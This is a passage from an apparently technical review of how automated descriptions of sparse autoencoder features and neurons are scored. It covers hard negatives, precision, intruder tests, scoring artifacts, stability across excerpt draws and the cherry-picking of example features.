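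Because the test covered every decile, it could show how the choice of excerpts given to the explainer affected its descriptions. One feature fires on buffers that separate things, and also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The description from its top excerpts mentions only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.93 for one based on the whole range. For a feature about food and leftovers, the description from top excerpts did better, scoring 0.89, while the one from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average, descriptions from top excerpts were better at rejecting text where the feature doesn't fire, but a test on strong excerpts alone would have hidden how much they missed in the lower deciles.

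### What a score of 0.90 means

Suppose a scorer with a description accepts 45 of 50 activating excerpts and 5 of 50 random ones. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating excerpts accepted and the share of silent ones rejected:

½ × (45/50 + 45/50) = 0.90

Now replace the random excerpts with 50 hard negatives, and suppose the scorer accepts 25 of them. Nothing about the feature or the description has changed, but the score falls to

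½ × (45/50 + 25/50) = 0.70

Neither number shows how the description would do on ordinary text, where the feature is almost always silent. If p is the share of cases in which the feature fires, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a scorer that judged tokens with these rates would have a precision of 0.00009 / 0.10008, so the feature would fire on only about 0.1% of the tokens the scorer accepted.

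Detection judges whole excerpts, which raises precision a little. This feature fires in at most 0.32% of 32-token excerpts, so the precision would be about 3%. Most readers would still expect much higher precision from a description that scores 0.90.

Fifty random excerpts are too few for this test, because the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6% even if the scorer accepts none of them. To be reasonably confident that at least half of the accepted excerpts activate the feature, a researcher would need about 1,000 random excerpts with no false alarms. Scoring that many costs more, but random excerpts are easy to collect, and a cheap scorer could read most of them.

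Balanced accuracy is fine for comparing two explainers on the same excerpts, but precision on ordinary text matters to someone who wants to use a description such as "this feature is about medical advice" to predict that the feature will fire when a user asks for medical advice.

### Results with hard negatives

Researchers can find hard negatives in several ways. The one that needs the fewest resources, which EleutherAI suggested in 2024, uses the SAE itself. Features with similar directions often respond to similar text, so an excerpt that activates a neighbouring feature but not the tested one is likely to be a hard negative. Paulo and colleagues explain that random excerpts can't replace these because most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a given word will rarely turn up in a random sample. Researchers then can't tell from the test whether a feature fires on the word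 everywhere or only in some contexts.

In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reported results for both kinds of negative in eight language models. For each of 100 randomly chosen features per model, the explainer saw up to ten top excerpts and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then judged up to 50 activating excerpts, 50 random silent ones and 50 hard negatives. The scores are on the same scale as those of Heap and colleagues, where guessing gives 0.5. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions and Mistral Small testing them, the scores for standard SAEs were:

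| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 |

The descriptions for Gemma-2-9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2 with random negatives, but the difference disappears with hard negatives. When the two models swapped roles, the averages were 0.757 and 0.679, so the choice of explainer and scorer also mattered less on the harder test. Much of the difference between good and mediocre scores on random text seems to come from recognising a general topic.

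A low score on hard negatives can come from the feature or the scorer rather than the description. An SAE sometimes has two features for nearly the same concept, each of which fires on part of the relevant text. An excerpt that activates only one of them may still fit the other's description, and a scorer who accepts it for the other feature will be marked wrong. Reading a few of the accepted hard negatives should show which is the cause. If they don't really fit the description, the scorer made a mistake.

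### A second look at high-scoring descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, from 2023, tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions, drawn at random from the best ones. These were the roughly 1,700 descriptions, 0.6% of the total, that scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

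If E is the set of texts that fit the description and a(q) is the neuron's highest activation on text q, the two measures are

precision = (texts in E with a(q) > 0) / (texts in E)

recall = (texts in E with a(q) > 0) / (texts with a(q) > 0)

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the text that matched a description failed to activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that did activate the neuron didn't match the description. F1, which combines the two scores, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero.

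These averages reflect errors on individual excerpts. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One described as responding to colour words fired on violet and pink but not magenta, and one for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not 2003.

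Both tests count any activation above zero as a firing. This makes high recall hard to achieve, because the description must account for even the faintest activations, and OpenAI had only said that these descriptions accounted for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. It makes high precision easier to achieve, because even a faint response to Thursday would have counted as a success, so the precision of 0.64 is more damaging than the recall result.

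Within this group, a neuron's simulation score was almost unrelated to its F1 (correlation −0.1). But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are usually weak. The result shows that a description scoring 0.95 is no safer to trust than one scoring 0.85, but one scoring 0.85 could still be better than one scoring 0.1.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect how the model handles the concepts in their descriptions. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would take a neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it into the run on 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using tasks that depend on those concepts.

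On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but much worse than neurons chosen by a simple measure of how closely their activation tracked the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure produced 80% of the effect, so the relevant neurons existed but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

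This is weaker evidence against any one description, because the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. An accurately described neuron could still have too small an effect to notice. For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues used interventions to score descriptions by how much more likely a scorer finds the description after reading text the model wrote with the feature amplified than after reading text it wrote normally. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, as one would expect if some features are easier to describe by their outputs.

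### New text written to match the excerpts

When a feature does not activate on text that fits its description, either the description is too broad or the feature is unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tried to measure the feature's reliability separately by leaving out the description. GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 activating excerpts, ten top-activating ones and five sampled with a preference for strong activations, and asked to write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of those ten texts on which it activates.

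An earlier version of the prompt included automated descriptions. These made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

One study tested an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had enough excerpts and still fired on at least 90% of them after the text was cropped to ten tokens on each side. Most of these had high sensitivity, measured as the share of ten new texts on which the feature fired. But of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most two.

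Ten texts are a small sample. A feature that fires on 80% of matching text would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would fire on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23. But the ten texts come from a single request, so if GPT-4.1-mini misinterpreted the excerpts, all ten could fail to activate the feature for the same reason.

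To check whether the generator had misunderstood the descriptions, the researchers mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their intended features with real activating excerpts and texts generated for other features. Annotators compared each text with the feature's excerpts without knowing its source. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. Misunderstanding by the generator can therefore explain few of the failures.

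Tian and colleagues mention one known cause of such gaps, feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity tends to keep the mathematics feature from activating on algebra, which the algebra feature already represents. The mathematics feature's top excerpts would still look excellent and would not reveal that it misses algebra. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, in all seven types the researchers compared. Someone who uses a feature to find every harmful request in a dataset should therefore test its sensitivity directly, even if its top excerpts all fit the description.

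The strict selection probably excluded many features that depend on longer context, since they would not have activated on cropped text. It removed 79% of the sample for this SAE, so the results mainly describe common features that respond to nearby words.

### Tests without a description

A clear feature can score badly because its description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by testing whether a reader can recognise the feature's excerpts without putting the pattern into words. In the main test, intruder detection, the reader sees four excerpts that activate the feature and one that activates only other features, and has to pick out the odd one. The tokens that activate the feature are marked, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The four activating excerpts come from the same decile of the feature's activation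 range.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper's own authors, who presumably had more practice than most readers, did the task on 105 features from SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Fuzzing agreed less well with human ratings, partly because the model and the people did the same task here.

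In a variation on the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different activation decile. With four excerpts from the top decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak excerpts and one from the top decile, its accuracy was only about 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because strong excerpts resemble each other more than weak ones do, so the strong excerpt looks the most typical of the group and the model picks a weak one instead.

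The paper's second method doesn't need a large language model. It turns excerpts into vectors and checks whether activating ones cluster together. For an activating query excerpt q, with activating excerpts e⁺ and silent ones e⁻, the score is based on

Δ = (1/N) ( Σ cos(q, e⁺) − Σ cos(q, e⁻) )

A positive Δ means the query lies closer to the other activating excerpts. Standard embedding models did poorly at this, perhaps because they don't represent what the marks around active tokens mean. The researchers therefore had to fine-tune one.

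Intruder tests are most useful alongside detection, because they don't measure whether a particular label is right. If readers easily find the intruder but the description scores badly in detection, the feature is probably clear and needs a better description. If both scores are low, another description is unlikely to help. Either test can mislead when the excerpts contain accidental clues, such as the number or position of the marks, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines for automated scores.

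### Crowd workers and inputs below the top

Human judgments are the natural check on automated ones, but they are expensive, and most crowdsourced studies have shown workers only a unit's strongest inputs. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues present a cheaper way to cover a neuron's whole activation range in image networks. Workers mark whether the described concept is present in each image, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations.

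The researchers would learn very little from most randomly chosen images, because the neuron is barely active and the concept is absent. They therefore showed the most informative images more often and gave them less weight in the average. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen counted one-twentieth as much, so the average still represented the whole dataset. This cut the number of images needed about 13-fold. A statistical model that combines the workers' unreliable answers cut the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together, the two methods made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

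An earlier version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), compares five description methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks. Two workers rated each of 90 images per neuron, and evaluating all 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions cost $720. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, here limited to one concept per neuron, did best. The researchers think this is because theirs was the only method designed to explain the entire range of activations. Methods that used only highly activating images tended to produce descriptions that were too specific and didn't fit weaker activations.

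Some caution is appropriate because two of the researchers had developed the winning method, and the test rewards exactly what that method was designed to do. But the finding matches what Paulo and colleagues saw in language models. The workers ranked the methods in the same order as an automated scorer based on SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

For its final study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used three workers and 180 images per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 per pair. The researchers still expected an error of 20–25% in the correlation for a single neuron. These errors largely cancel out when averaged over a hundred neurons, so the method is good enough to show which explainer is better, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular neuron has the right label.

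## Errors in the test scores

A test score is evidence about a description only if the scorer needs the description to answer correctly and other excerpts would have given a similar score. Two studies in 2026 found that it isn't safe to assume either condition holds.

### Right answers without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for its features. The main sample had 1,001 test runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run used 20 excerpts where the feature fires and five where it doesn't. The scorers, almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether the marked tokens fitted the description, with a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the text or the description, gives 0.979.

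This works because of how the software builds the excerpts. Each is 17 tokens long, and the peak activation is usually on the ninth. In activating excerpts, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, which nearly always includes the ninth. Silent excerpts have no activations, so it marks random tokens instead. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every silent excerpt, and almost never on the ninth token.

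Silent excerpts also get more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. The software bases the number of marks in silent excerpts on all the active tokens in the activating excerpts, including those too weak to be marked. Counting marks is therefore enough to score 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in silent excerpts were in truly random places, the middle-token rule would score only 0.880, and its lead over the models would not be statistically significant. The result for the number of marks is more certain because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

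Other test data have similar problems:

| Test data | Clue | Score from the clue alone | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | a mark on the middle token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software | a mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | not tested |
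| OpenAI's simulation data, GPT-2 XL | order of the excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracies. The Gemma row covers only 12 features. The peak can be anywhere in these features' longer excerpts, so the middle token is almost useless there (0.552), but the answer can still be inferred from the number of marks. EleutherAI's software has another fault, which Chen found by accident. It uses the same seed to choose excerpts for writing explanations and for testing them, so the explainer had already seen ten of each feature's 50 test excerpts.

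### Strong excerpts and strong tokens

OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, higher than GPT-4 achieved using the descriptions. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used it to make predictions. Still, a simulator could get the same score by distinguishing the five strongest excerpts from the rest, without knowing which tokens in them activate the neuron.

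The highest correlation anyone can reach by predicting a single value for each excerpt is

η = √( variation between excerpts ÷ total variation )

where variation means the sum of squared differences from the mean. In the example from the previous section, with activations of 10, 6, 10 and 6 in one excerpt and four zeros in the other, 128 of the total variation of 144 lies between the excerpts. The square root of 128/144 is 0.94, exactly the score of the simulator that predicted 8 throughout the first excerpt and 0 throughout the second. On OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288. Someone who knew each excerpt's average activation, but nothing about its tokens, would therefore beat GPT-4 easily.

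Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts, which can change how a comparison looks. For example, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, scored 0.197 on the same neurons and descriptions, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About three quarters of that lead came from predicting better which excerpts were strong.

### Whether the scorers used the clues

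A clue does no harm if the scorer ignores it. Chen checked three scorers on a set of 50 features. The best evidence on whether they used a mark in the middle as a clue comes from excerpts where it points to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 of these for each scorer. Eleven were activating excerpts without a mark in the middle, and each scorer accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were silent excerpts with a mark in the middle, and the scorers rejected them all. There is no sign that the scorers relied on the middle token. They did tend to be more accurate on features where the number of marks was more informative. They may have used that number as a clue, or features that fire on few tokens may be easier to judge.

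Chen also tested whether the position of the peak changes which features score best. Jev simulated activations for 49 features, first on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts and then on windows cut at random positions. Its scores on the excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the random windows, and of 0.51 with how well the middle-token clue worked for each feature. Chen had decided in advance to count the clue as harmful if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, but it was lower.

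The study found no sign that the clue reorders features, though the test could easily miss a moderate effect. In trials with artificial scores, the test detected harm only once the clue's weight reached 0.6. However, the average score fell from 0.478 on stored excerpts to 0.331 on the new windows. Part of that drop may be because the new windows are longer and include more random text.

A scorer trained on these excerpts is more likely to learn patterns that don't depend on a feature's description. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so most of the 0.526 came from where the tokens were and which kinds of token tend to activate features.

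### The shuffled-description control

A simple way to check how much a description contributes to its score is to repeat the test on the same excerpts but give the scorer another feature's description. If the score barely falls, the correct description contributed little.

The scores on the randomly cut windows are an example of a good result. Each window is 64 tokens long. For each feature, about five windows are cut around a firing, with the peak at a random position, and five are chosen at random. Always predicting the same position, the best one across all features, gives a correlation of only 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models clearly used the descriptions, and most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a window.

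When Paulo and colleagues assigned descriptions to the wrong features, detection and fuzzing scores fell to near chance, so clues in the excerpts themselves probably did little to raise their main scores.

Removing the clues takes some care. When Chen joined four stored excerpts into one passage, the peaks were in the middle of each excerpt, and predicting those four positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. The beginning-of-sequence marker also affects the activations. Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's values of 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it. Without the marker, the first real word takes on the huge internal values usually found at the first position.

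For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from activating excerpts onto silent ones. The best balanced accuracy possible from marks alone is

½ (1 + d)

where d is the largest difference between the two kinds of excerpt in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. If 98% of activating excerpts and 2% of silent ones have a mark in the middle, d is at least 0.96, and a score of 0.98 is possible. Copying the patterns makes d zero, so marks alone give 0.5. Nobody has yet scored features on excerpts built this way.

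### Different excerpts, different scores

Even a scorer that uses the description properly may give the same feature very different scores on different occasions. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus**: the Pile, C4 (another general web corpus), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw**: five random draws of ten excerpts from each feature's top 100.
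- **Explainer**: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording**: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash scored every description on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced purity, which measures whether a feature activates strongly only on the described concept. A model rates how clearly each text contains the concept, and *FADE* discards the doubtful texts and ranks the rest by activation. If the ranking goes concept, concept, other, concept, precision at the three concept texts is 1, 1 and ¾, and purity is the average, 0.92.

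To measure stability, Van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes between runs. Suppose features' true averages typically differ by 0.1, but each score typically changes by 0.2 between runs. The ICC is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so a fifth of the variation reflects real differences between features. By convention, ICCs below 0.5 are poor and those above 0.75 are good. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

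| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing made little difference except to fuzzing scores, while changing the sample or the corpus made every score unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing should not be used alone. But their fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55, barely above chance, compared with a median of about 0.75 for Paulo and colleagues. A test can't rank features reliably when nearly all of them score close to chance, so this version of fuzzing may be worse than most.

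The rankings also changed between draws. Two random lists of ten from the 239 Pythia features in the draw experiment would share 0.4 features on average. The top ten by simulation score overlapped no more than chance between draws, for both Pythia and Apertus. The top ten by detection score overlapped no more than chance for Apertus and about twice as much as chance for Pythia. Fuzzing gave the most stable lists, but for Pythia they still shared only two or three features out of ten. Someone who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore get an almost entirely different ten with another draw.

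Ties may explain some of this for detection. With ten activating and ten non-activating excerpts, scores come in steps of 0.05, so many features share a score, and which features rank in the top ten depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

### What went wrong between draws

One Pythia feature responds to algebra. Its descriptions from the five draws are almost the same, and three are identical as printed: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Those three scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01 on simulation, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test excerpts and that comparing descriptions can't reveal it.

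For Pythia, the mean simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature had its own independent random draw, differences between draws would largely cancel out over more than 200 features. The five draws also had the same order by mean score for Apertus as for Pythia. Something must have affected most features in the same way, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every top 100.

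A shift like this lowers the ICC because it counts as variation within features. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC for Pythia only to about 0.1, which is still very poor. A uniform shift also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain why the top-ten lists don't match.

### Comparing SAEs

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures and estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. The architecture's share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 15%, compared with 46% for the corpus. The figures in the paper's text, including 59% for the draw, differ somewhat from those in its table, but in both, the four procedural choices together account for far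 more of the variation than the architecture on every test.

These errors seriously weaken comparisons between papers, which often use different corpora, excerpts and explainers. They matter less when one paper tests two SAEs in exactly the same way, since many of them then affect both scores. Under fixed conditions on Pythia, the standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and the Matryoshka SAE 0.60, but they scored almost the same on fuzzing. The evidence for both results is weak because they come from a single draw on a single corpus.

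A feature may be easier to describe on one kind of text than another, as Van der Ben and colleagues point out, so low agreement between corpora doesn't always mean that a score is noisy. One Pythia feature had descriptions about infections and diseases on three corpora but about computer viruses on GitHub code. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four, so it probably represents a broader idea of viruses. Another feature's description on the Pile was about products and services and scored 0.81, while its description on Wikipedia was about disclosures and directives and scored 0.44.

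The researchers report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, and attribute it to which excerpts happened to be in each sample. This is very plausible, because each sample had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Specialisation is a poor explanation, because both corpora are general web text. A larger sample from each corpus would help separate the two explanations.

### Scores that miss broad descriptions

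Some scores are unreliable because they hardly change when a description becomes much worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 measures by damaging the correct labels for a concept in two ways. The first was to remove half the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The second was to add random labels until there were twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

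Balanced accuracy can stay high while precision is poor. If a feature fires on 1,000 of a million excerpts, and a description fits those and 1,000 others, the description's precision is only 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995.

On real units, adding false labels noticeably lowered balanced accuracy in only 54% of cases, AUC (the measure Heap and colleagues used) in 59%, and correlation on a mixture of top and random excerpts in 60%. It lowered F1 and correlation on a uniform sample in over 99% of cases. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap divided by combined area (the score from *Network Dissection*), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation was also the best at identifying the right description for units whose concept was already known, such as the output units of an image classifier.

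Tests that generate new text from a description have the opposite bias and favour narrow descriptions. If the description is "dogs" but the feature responds to all pets, every generated text about dogs will activate it, and the test will not include any text about cats.

### A bad description or an unclear feature

Intruder tests can help tell a bad description from an unclear feature. Puri and colleagues instead use several measures to do this. Besides purity, they test whether text written from the description activates the feature, whether natural text containing the concept activates it more than other text does, and whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about the concept.

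One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Text written from that description failed to activate the feature, while the measures based on natural text stayed high, so the feature was clear and the description needed more detail. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but the feature had low purity because it also fired strongly on other things, which rewording the main concept would not fix.

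A description's score on one measure can be a poor guide to its scores on others. Puri and colleagues took a sample of Choi and colleagues' descriptions and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. Compared with the whole sample, these descriptions did only slightly better on two of the other measures and worse on purity.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put people back into the process. Their software shows an expert a feature's excerpts, three descriptions from different models, and three scores for each description. The expert sorts features into five categories:

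- The descriptions fit.
- They miss a pattern in the form of the text, such as a shared prefix.
- They miss a pattern in its topic or tone.
- The feature has no coherent pattern.
- The feature and a similar one divide a single concept arbitrarily.

An example of the last category is a pair of Gemma 2 9B features. One fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", and the other fires only on "state". This resembles feature absorption, and the exception is obvious only when someone reads the two features' lists of examples together.

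Three experts each spent about two hours labelling features or pairs of features, and a classifier extended their labels to all 16,384 features of the SAE. By this method, 45–51% of features had good descriptions and 43–46% had no coherent pattern. If these estimates are right, better prompts for the explainer would fix only a small part of the problem.

One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, checked the labels by independently labelling the 233 features that at least one expert had fully classified by hand. Using the scores alone, the software classified 58% of the incoherent features as well described and only 10% as incoherent. Individual experts, together with their classifiers, recognised 67–87% of the incoherent features. The F1 score averaged over the five categories was 0.36 for the scores alone, 0.37–0.41 for individual experts and 0.62 for all three together.

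The percentages for the whole SAE are much less certain. Experts' hand labels had an F1 of 0.60–0.65 and the classifiers' labels had 0.23–0.29, but nearly all 16,384 labels came from the classifiers. Difficult features were overrepresented in the test, so the classifiers may do better on the rest. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the features labelled "no coherent pattern" may include polysemantic features and features that can be understood only from their outputs. The feature that prepares the model to write about reputation, for example, could easily get this label.

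Test scores can be too high or too low. Tian and colleagues found high-scoring features that missed matching text, and eight of these fired on none of the ten new texts. Three of the eight may have failed because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. The researchers also read the excerpts for eight features that scored 0.6 or less but fired on at least 80% of the new texts, and most of these features seemed interpretable.

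### What to ask for beside a score

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and the kind of text in it
- how many activating excerpts the researchers used and how they chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features

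They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give. The second threshold is lenient, since two top-ten lists drawn from 239 features need to share only one feature to meet it.

The scorer, the model that tests the descriptions, should also be counted as a source of error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average score of 0.551 for the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral tested them, and 0.669 when the two models swapped roles.

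A reader should ask for a few other results as well:

- **The score with shuffled descriptions**, on the same excerpts and with the same scorer.
- **The best score possible without a description**, using only the position of the peak, the marks and the order of the excerpts.
- **Separate results for activating and silent excerpts**, with hard negatives among the silent ones, and an estimate of precision on ordinary text.
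- **The correlation within excerpts**, if the test is simulation.
- **Confirmation that the explainer didn't see the test excerpts**, preferably from comparing the two sets directly, since a repeated seed can mix them without anyone noticing.

For a claim about one feature, that feature's scores from several draws matter more than the average for the whole SAE. Shuffling the descriptions is the easiest of these checks to add, because it needs no new excerpts and only one more run of the scorer.

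## Cherry-picking of features and excerpts

A paper about an SAE with thousands of features can show only a few, usually with about five excerpts and one description each. Researchers therefore choose which features to show, which of each feature's top excerpts to print, and which description to keep when several fit. The choice of features can make the whole SAE look more interpretable than it is, while the choice of excerpts can make a feature look more specific and the choice of description can make its meaning look more certain.

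### Picked features and random ones

Suppose an SAE has 4,096 features, and only 5% of them look clear, all by accident. A team could still pick ten clear examples to print from about 205. If the team drew ten features at random instead, the chance that all ten looked clear would be about one in ten trillion. Ten clear features are therefore very strong evidence about the SAE if they were drawn at random, but almost no evidence about the typical feature if the team picked them.

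It would help to know how many features the team read to find ten clear ones. Reading in random order, the team would have to read about 200 features if 5% are clear, but only about 14 if 70% are.

A random sample gives an estimate with a known margin of error. Suppose a researcher draws 20 features and finds 14 of them clear. With p = 0.7 for the share in the sample, n = 20 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

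( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

This gives a range from about 48% to 85%, which is wide but easily rules out 5%. With 70 clear features out of 100, the range narrows to 60–78%. The size of the SAE hardly matters, so a sample of 20 random features gives about as precise an estimate for an SAE with 34 million features as for one with 4,096.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined 30 random features from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. They judged 60% to 97% of the features in each layer interpretable, with an average of 80%. The formula above gives a range of 42–75% for layer 8, where 18 of the 30 features were interpretable, and 63–90% for layer 5, where 24 were. These ranges overlap, so the difference between the two layers could be chance. The average is based on 360 features,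 so its sampling error is only about four percentage points.

That margin of error accounts only for chance in which features were sampled. Kissane and colleagues warn that human judgment may also be flawed, and reading more features wouldn't stop an annotator from seeing patterns that aren't there.

### The pool behind a random sample

Results from a random sample apply only to the pool it was drawn from. Kissane and colleagues sampled only live features. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead features and 292 very rare ones, leaving 3,636 of their 4,096. If 90% of those were clear, they would make up about 80% of the full set.

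Leaving out dead features is reasonable, since they have no excerpts to read, but they can be the majority in a large SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that roughly 65% of the features were dead in its largest SAE, which had about 34 million. If 80% of the live features were clear, only 28% of all the features would be clear. A paper can report either percentage, as long as it also reports how many features it left out.

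*ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 features per SAE uniformly at random from a pool it calls "interpretable features". The name is misleading because features enter the pool by passing an activation threshold and having a minimum number of contexts, before GPT-4o reads the top-activating contexts and scores the features. The average score fairly summarizes the features that pass, but an SAE with few such features could outscore one with many, so anyone comparing SAEs this way also needs the size of each pool.

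Van der Ben and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing features from the full SAE, applying their threshold afterwards, and reporting how many they drew.

### Choosing by activation strength

Some recent papers choose features by a numerical rule, which at least stops authors from picking whichever ones look best. Two 2026 papers on image networks rank features by average activation, but they average over different things.

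*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) first drops features that are active on too few image patches, then keeps the 200 with the highest average activation over all images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) averages each feature's activation over only the 50 patches that activate it most strongly, and keeps the top 100 of 8,192 features.

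The difference can reverse a ranking. Take two invented features:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches on which it fires | 1% | 50% |
| Activation when it fires | 5 | 0.2 |
| Average over all patches | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average over its top 50 patches | 5 | 0.2 |

Ranking features by their average activation over all patches favours those that activate often but weakly, while averaging over only the top patches favours those that activate rarely but strongly. A reader who knows only that a paper shows "the most active features" can't tell which kind to expect, and either kind may be less clear than the rest of the SAE's features.

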